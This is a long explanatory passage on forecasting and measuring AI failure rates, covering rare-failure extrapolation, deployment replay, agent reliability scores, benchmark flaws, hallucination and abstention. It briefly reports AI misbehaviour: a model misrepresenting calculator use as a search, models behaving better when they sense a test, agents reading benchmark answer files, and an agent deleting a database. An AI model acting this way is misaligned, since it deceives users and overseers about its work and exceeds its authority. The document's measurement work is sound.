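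The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the worst should score roughly as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

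ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 900 queries, one query in 90 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 900 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries.

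| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 900 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 9,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 90,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. They measured how likely four versions of Claude were to give one particular harmful sentence in reply. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried, including tests with only 100 queries. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. In the example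 above, the worst query might fail anywhere from 0.17% to 17% of the time.

A company usually cares less about the single worst query than about its overall failure rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all queries. Many small risks can add up. If each of 90,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad answer is 59%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

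The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in these experiments because the researchers split a single pool of generated queries. Real users may change what they ask, and attackers will adapt to whatever the model refuses. Even when the distributions match, a small test can miss a rare, dangerous kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test contains none, the line describes only the common queries, and the forecast may be far too low.

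In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took toxic-marked prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, divided them at random into test and deployment sets, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This is more worrying than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported, because the prompts came from real people.

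Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, the training cut the squared forecast error for one small model to about a third and barely changed its ordinary answers. The method needs a large set of scored queries, so it makes sense mainly for developers who expect to make many forecasts.

### Checking forecasts after release

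OpenAI has a huge supply of recent conversations with real users, which most testers lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removed identifying details, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An LLM grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the same grader counted them again in real traffic.

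OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results, although they revised them after the release, when they had improved the simulation. Overall, replay was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

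The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader found 35.2. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which mattered more than changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without these differences.

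Models can rarely distinguish replay from real use, which is another advantage over ordinary tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with customers. When researchers gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether they came from a test, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the conventional tests as tests.

Accurate forecasts do not show that the grader is accurate. If it misses half of all lies about tools, the rates measured before and after release will agree, but both will be half the true rate. Replay also cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would mean 5,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion messages a day. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure rarer failures, by replaying more of the conversations that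 are likely to go wrong.

Outsiders can try the same method with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. Despite the age of the conversations, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest. Old chats contain little of the tool use in which those failures arise.

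A mobile carrier could test each new model its provider offers by replaying its own billing conversations. If 100,000 replayed replies contained no serious failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below one in 33,000 replies, assuming that the conversations were independent and the grader missed no failures. That limit applies to single replies, and the failure rate per dispute could be higher because a dispute may take ten replies.

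## What measurements of current models show

A developer can replay its own customers' conversations, but outsiders who want to compare models have to rely on benchmarks. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the success rate. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton ran agents on each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. In February 2026 they reported on 14 models released over 18 months and concluded that accuracy had risen substantially while reliability had risen only modestly. The final version covers 15 models released over about two years, the latest being Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026, and reaches the same conclusion.

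### Twelve scores for reliability

The study uses two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer simulated by an LLM and can look up and change bookings. A run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should.

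The researchers computed twelve scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The last column below gives the lowest and highest values among the 15 agents on the study's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Score | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
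| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Share that remains when data formats and tool names change | 0.82–1.00 |
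| Robustness | Prompts | Share that remains when the wording of the request changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual success | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that the agent was more confident about a success than about a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Overall quality of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
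| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the violations that do occur | 0.39–0.88 |

If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

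The Brier score compares the agent's confidence c, from 0 to 1, with the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

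### What the scores show

The gap between accuracy and reliability is clearest in some older GAIA results. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.76, and another with 71.5% accuracy and a score of 0.82. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, identifies them as GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Accuracy more than tripled in those 19 months, while reliability rose by 0.06. On the updated dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Scores on τ-bench improved somewhat more, perhaps because its small set of tools gives an agent fewer ways to make mistakes.

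In February, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Readers then spotted an error in the formula, which gave a task a score of zero unless all its runs agreed. The February figures are therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result, which is arguably easier to interpret than the corrected score. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

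Across the dashboard's 15 agents, rewording requests reduced accuracy by an average of 14% from its normal level, compared with 5% for format changes and 3% for tool failures. All three figures are slightly too high because the formula counts any improvement as no change. GPT-4o had reworded each request in five ways to resemble hurried typing. One question about the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Another version of the same question mentioned Paris, which the original had left for the agent to work out, so the rewording sometimes changed how hard a task was.

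The software for the fault test made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to the code in the paper's appendix, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned a fault to the agent, so the high scores are little evidence of how agents cope with a tool that stays broken.

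Recent models are much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, and guessing would give 0.50. Its calibration score of 0.80 is about what it would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence therefore hardly helps a user decide which answers to check.

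Rule violations became much rarer, falling from 33% of tasks for the least accurate agent to 1% for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The remaining violations were not clearly milder, since ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was of at least medium severity. The scale is also lenient. An LLM judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and the harm formula counts ratings of 6 to 8 as medium, although they are labeled "high" in the judge's instructions, with exposure of personal data as an example.

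The study is too small to show that severe violations are rare enough for critical work. The researchers kept 26 τ-bench tasks and ran each five times, for a total of 130 conversations. Even if none of these contained a severe violation, the upper limit on the rate would be about 2.3%, or 11% if a task's five runs always had the same outcome.

### Is the overall score a measure of reliability?

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the dashboard has 16.7% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.80, while an agent with 62.2% accuracy scores 0.69. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate how an agent fails from how often it fails. They argue that an agent with a fixed, identifiable set of failures is easier to deploy safely than one that fails at random. That is a good reason to measure consistency,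 but a company still needs to know how often the agent fails.

The separation is also incomplete, because the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that claims 90% confidence in everything it does would have a Brier score of 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures in either case. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. Reliability rises from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest-ranked, and the Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.

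Whether reliability lags accuracy also depends on the scale used. Between the same two agents, the error rate falls from 83% to 25%, or by 70%. The gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1.0 falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by 58%. By this comparison, the two have improved at fairly similar rates. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that progress on reliability can be slower than progress on accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. They also acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years, though they don't expect progress to follow that line.

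The individual scores are the more useful results, and other researchers have started to use them separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends most of the same measurements but keeps them separate, and has the tester set a minimum for each before running any tests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

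Rabanser and colleagues say they are not measuring reliability in the engineer's sense, which is the probability of working without failure. They argue that for agents in general, nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests will arrive or what the operating conditions are. This is true of a general assistant that may visit any web page, but the company with the billing assistant can settle all three for its own product and then measure the failure rate directly.

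The researchers also argue that their tests could have given early warning of well-known incidents, such as when a coding agent deleted a company's database. But they matched the tests to the incidents afterwards and did not run the tests on the systems involved.

### Why the same request gets different answers

The Princeton researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. At this setting a model always picks the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. Its answers still vary between runs, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 at each step, while 4 + 4 + 1,000 comes to 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

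A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which its chips add numbers, which can slightly change the result. Usually the change is too small to matter. But if two words are almost equally likely, it can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different word. An agent might call a different tool as a result.

Engineers can remove this variation by making the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size, though this slows the model somewhat. Reproducible outputs make errors easier to investigate, and testers need to run each exact request only once, but the answers can still be wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 requests. With reproducible outputs, it might answer about 900 of them correctly every time and 100 wrongly every time. Outcome consistency would rise from about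 0.64 to 1.0, but the failure rate would still be 10%, and customers who got a wrong answer could no longer get a better one by repeating the request.

Even when the computation is reproducible, adding a comma to a request may change the answer. An agent's surroundings also change between runs. Web pages used in GAIA are updated, and the LLM that plays τ-bench's customer may word its replies differently. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the Princeton researchers ran them on the providers' default settings. Some of the variation in those models' results may therefore come from random sampling.

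*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same result, so any remaining variation comes from the model. It cites earlier work by Mehta and colleagues, in which agents answering questions took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average in ten runs, and inconsistent behaviour predicted failure. A company could therefore run an important request several times and send it to a person if the agent's actions differ.

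In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), rerunning 50 tasks changed the score on 18% of them for a GPT-Sol agent and 46% for a Claude Sonnet agent. Successes tended to get worse when repeated and failures tended to get better, so the average hardly moved. A benchmark's overall score can therefore be stable even when many individual results change. The share of tasks with varying scores was also unstable. It was only 25.3% in a separate set of runs with the same Sonnet configuration, on 87 tasks that included the original 50.

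Over those 87 tasks, about 78% of the variation in Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks and 22% from differences between runs of the same task, so most failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Toloka, which sells data and testing services for AI, reports a similar pattern in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs, and about 60% on the most generous scoring. If it had had a 60% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 8% of them in all five runs, so it must have solved many tasks nearly every time and failed many others nearly every time.

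### Success on whole pieces of work

Completing a whole task is closer to what employers want from a model than answering a question correctly. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests recent models on 122 professional tasks from 55 industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4%, but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. If every pass earned full marks, the failed tasks would have averaged about 58%, so much of the failed work was partly right. An employer who can use only work that passes would have to reject or repair the model's work on more than half of the tasks.

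The pass rate doesn't show whether the agent would pass the same tasks again, or how much harm its failures would do. A client can reject an ugly logo at a glance and lose only some time, but may pay for a financial model without noticing a wrong formula, and then act on it.

The ranking of the models is uncertain too. The sixth-placed model passes 41% of the tasks, six tasks fewer than the leader. With so few tasks, the 95% interval around the leader's pass rate extends about nine percentage points either side, so a different set of tasks could easily change the order of the top six. The models also ran with different agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-6 Astra, which may account for part of the gaps between them.

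### Errors in the benchmarks

A benchmark can't establish a failure rate lower than its own error rate. If 2% of its answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail 2% of the time. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed complete conversations from the airline section of τ-bench and found that 24 of the 50 tasks had a wrong answer, an answer that contradicted the airline's policy, or an ambiguous description.

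Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks. Accuracy rose, and calibration improved because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But with so few tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 15 points either side. Discrimination is even less certain, because it depends on comparing the successes with a handful of failures.

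The problem with GAIA was that agents could find the answers. While preparing the final version of their study, the Princeton researchers found the correct answer in a file that the agent could read. The names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. According to Princeton University, the team closed these routes and repaired faults that had made the test too hard. One was a missing software component that caused the agent to fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Scores from before and after the repairs are not strictly comparable, even for the same model.

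Some apparent failures of a model come from its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes on their results. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on this benchmark with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the HAL team's own scaffold, especially after people corrected some grading errors. The team then declared the benchmark solved. A company that buys the same model but builds its own scaffold may get quite different results from the published ones.

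*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes keeping solved benchmarks in use by measuring consistency, calibration and discrimination once accuracy no longer separates the models. The paper applies this to five agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with five more runs of each. Repeated runs can reveal differences that a single run misses, but they don't add new tasks, so a model that solved 100 out of 100 tasks on every run could still fail on up to 3% of similar tasks.

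## Confidence, abstention and the limits of removing errors

A model that gets 90% of its tasks right is much safer to use if it declines the other 10% than if it gets them wrong. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else, when an error is likely. It requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, which many of the agents in the Princeton study lacked. The model must also decline when its confidence is low, but most models tend to guess instead.

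### Why models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, trace such plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, to two stages of training.

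In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will produce errors even if the text contains none, because writing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random errors. Any base model can sort this pile: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's own error rate then satisfies

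error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own output clears the threshold and how often the training text does. Standard training keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its fit to the text just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

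For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no method can pick out the right date, and the sorting will be wrong about half the time. The bound doubles that rate, which gives an error rate close to 100% on such birthdays.

A method Alan Turing devised for a similar problem gives an estimate of how often a model will meet a fact like this. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions of birthdays in a text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then the next mention has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts allowances for chance, which are large for small samples. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least 8% after a million mentions and 18% after 100 million.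 In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

This explanation covers only arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. Other errors occur because the model is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better models can remove this second kind of error, but a model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, by reasoning.

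### Why guessing pays

In the second stage, developers train the base model to be helpful and accurate. They could also train it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of k points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

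p − k(1 − p)

by answering. With no penalty this is simply p, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday beats abstaining. With a penalty, answering pays only if

p > k/(1 + k)

A penalty of 1 makes the threshold 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75% and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. To set a threshold t, the tester should choose a penalty of t/(1 − t). (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

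Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 right and 360 wrong. The model that guesses has higher accuracy, at 64% to 60%. But if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores 280 and the model that abstains scores 600.

A company can use the same calculation to decide when its assistant should answer. The billing assistant in the earlier example saves $3 per conversation, and each failure costs $60. A correct conversation is worth $3 and a failed one loses $57, so the penalty is 19 times the gain and the confidence threshold is 95%. For the dosing adviser, the threshold is 99.99%. Both figures assume that abstaining costs no more than having staff handle the case from the start.

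Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not be enough while the best-known rankings reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine reduces hallucinations but doesn't change the incentive, since a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, as the researchers did not train models under both scoring rules to see how much difference the penalty makes.

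### How often current models guess

One well-known test already has a penalty. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

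hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of them on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one. It is easily confused with the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

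The table shows what these rates mean for all the questions on the test. Some entries are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two, and by more in the last column.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | −30 |
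| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess on. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it must get between 12% and 20% of all the questions wrong. Argon gets 2% wrong but leaves half the test unanswered.

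The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 leads easily when the penalty is one point. If it were nine points, Argon would lead and both Claude models would do worse than a program that always answers "I don't know". That comparison is a little unfair, since a model told about the larger penalty might abstain more.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the third lowest on the test. The rate also depends on the questions and the settings. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the model that scored 4% a month later. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50% over the same period. Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning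 effort and 4% at medium effort. Like other benchmark scores, these figures don't measure how often a real product fails, since its model can often look up the answer.

### Do larger models still abstain less?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) measured almost the same quantity in older models. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and text-editing tasks. They worded each task in 15 ways and classed every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

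The larger, more instructable models were right more often but declined fewer questions, and by GPT-4 declining had almost disappeared. When models didn't give a correct answer, they became much more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. They didn't decline hard questions much more often than easy ones, and there was hardly any level of difficulty at which a user could count on them not to make mistakes.

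The early base models often produced text that didn't answer the question at all. The researchers counted this as avoidance, so some of the drop in avoidance wasn't a loss of caution. Later models gave more "I don't know" answers, but avoidance still fell overall. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had penalised hedging, which fits the explanation that Kalai and colleagues gave a year later.

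The study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues separately published dozens of examples of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common these problems are.

Many leading models still guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported hallucination rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4 when the test began. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra is at 59%, nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. But total errors have fallen a lot. GPT-5 got 39% of the original questions right and about 49% wrong, while Fable 5.2 gets 12% of a harder set wrong. The Gemini 4 models also show that a large, instructable model can abstain most of the time when it doesn't have the answer. The trend that Zhou and colleagues found therefore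 probably resulted from how developers trained their models and was not an unavoidable effect of size.

### Theorems that call hallucination inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no LLM can ever be free of hallucinations. The best known is by Xu and colleagues, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). It defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor:

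1. List every possible LLM, including every stage of its training, as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on.
2. List every possible input as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
3. Define the correct output for s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, the correct output for s₂ as something other than h₁'s or h₂'s, and continue in the same way.

The first model is then wrong on every input, the second on every input from s₂ onwards, and the millionth on every input from the millionth onwards. Every model is therefore wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data.

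The proof is valid, but it constructs a "truth" to contradict every model. It doesn't show that billing policy or medicine has this structure. Infinitely many errors also don't imply a high failure rate. A model might fail on every request longer than a million words, which is an infinite set, and never fail in service because no customer writes one. Those requests have a frequency of zero in the formula for the probability of failure on demand. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which all models fail on the same fixed truth, and still argues that the probability of such errors can be made negligible.

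Other proofs start from the limits of computation. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Banerjee and colleagues that reduces the detection of hallucinations to the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The paper's own theorem is about how models draw on their knowledge as they answer.

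Many of these results don't apply to a system that can abstain. For example, a system could run a program for an hour, answer "it stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, even though nobody can build a system that always answers correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound doesn't rule this out, because such a system is badly calibrated as measured by δ. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

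If a system can answer "I don't know", Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to it only when that answer counts as wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid hallucinations by never answering, so what matters is how many inputs it can answer without hallucinating. For some classes of problem, computability theory proves that no system can answer every input this way. For most commercial uses, the practical limit is much tighter and depends on how well the model's confidence scores identify its errors.

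### Choosing when to answer

Selective answering means abstaining when confidence falls below a set threshold. Suppose staff at carrier B, whose assistant fails in 6.75% of conversations, check 10,000 conversations and group them by the assistant's confidence. The figures are invented.

| Confidence | Conversations | Failures | Share answered if this is the lowest level accepted | Failure rate among those answered | Net gain |
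|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 5,000 | 20 | 50% | 0.4% | $13,800 |
| 95% to 99% | 2,000 | 60 | 70% | 1.1% | $16,200 |
| 80% to 95% | 2,000 | 220 | 90% | 3.3% | $9,000 |
| Below 80% | 1,000 | 375 | 100% | 6.75% | −$10,500 |

If the assistant answers everything, carrier B loses money, as before. With a threshold of 95%, the assistant answers 70% of customers and the carrier makes $16,200. A stricter threshold would cut the failure rate further, but the carrier would also give up 2,000 conversations that are profitable on average.

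The gain comes entirely from discrimination. If the confidence scores carried no information, each group would have a failure rate of 6.75%, and a threshold would reduce the loss only by reducing the number of conversations. Calibration matters less here, because the carrier can read each group's real failure rate from the table. The carrier should choose the threshold on one set of conversations and measure the failure rate on another, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by luck.

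An average can also hide differences between groups of customers in how often they get an answer. Carrier B's failures are mostly in disputes about roaming charges, so the assistant would probably decline to answer many travellers but answer nearly everyone who was charged twice.

A system that often abstains can have a low published error rate even if many of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for limiting only the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. If a system answers 1% of questions and gets half of those wrong, that probability is 0.5%, but a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance of being misled. The paper aims instead to control the probability that an answer is correct when the model gives one.

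### Conformal prediction

Carrier B chose its threshold by looking at a table. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee, and it works even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it to LLM answers in 2024, as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) explains. Their method removes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest:

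1. Collect n requests from actual use, and have the model answer them. This is the calibration set.
2. Split each answer into separate claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people check which claims are true.
3. For each answer, write down the highest confidence score of any false claim, or zero if every claim is true. Removing all claims up to this score would leave only true ones.
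4. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the n numbers from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the quantile that serves as the threshold.
5. In service, remove every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and α set at 10%, the threshold is the 90th number. If that number is 0.85 and a new answer contains three claims scoring 0.97, 0.91 and 0.60, the customer sees only the first two.

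The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its own number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the filter removes every false claim. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes no ties. The guarantee requires no theory of how the model works. It needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the calibration cases could have arrived in any order with equal probability.

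In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments on factual questions and mathematics, the method gave guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output. That could be useful for a first draft, but 10% to 20% of answers could still contain a false claim, and stricter guarantees require removing more claims. An empty answer satisfies any guarantee. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), which extends the approach to summaries, explains that a filter's quality therefore depends on how many claims it keeps. A better model or confidence score allows the filter to keep more.

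Very low error rates also require large calibration sets. For the dosing adviser's 0.01%, position (n + 1)(1 − α) falls within the ranking of n checked answers only if n is at least 9,999. With fewer checked answers, the only safe threshold removes everything.

**The guarantee is an average** over calibration sets, among other things. A company that calibrates once with 99 answers and a 90% target may get anything from about 83% to 95%. With 1,000 answers, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

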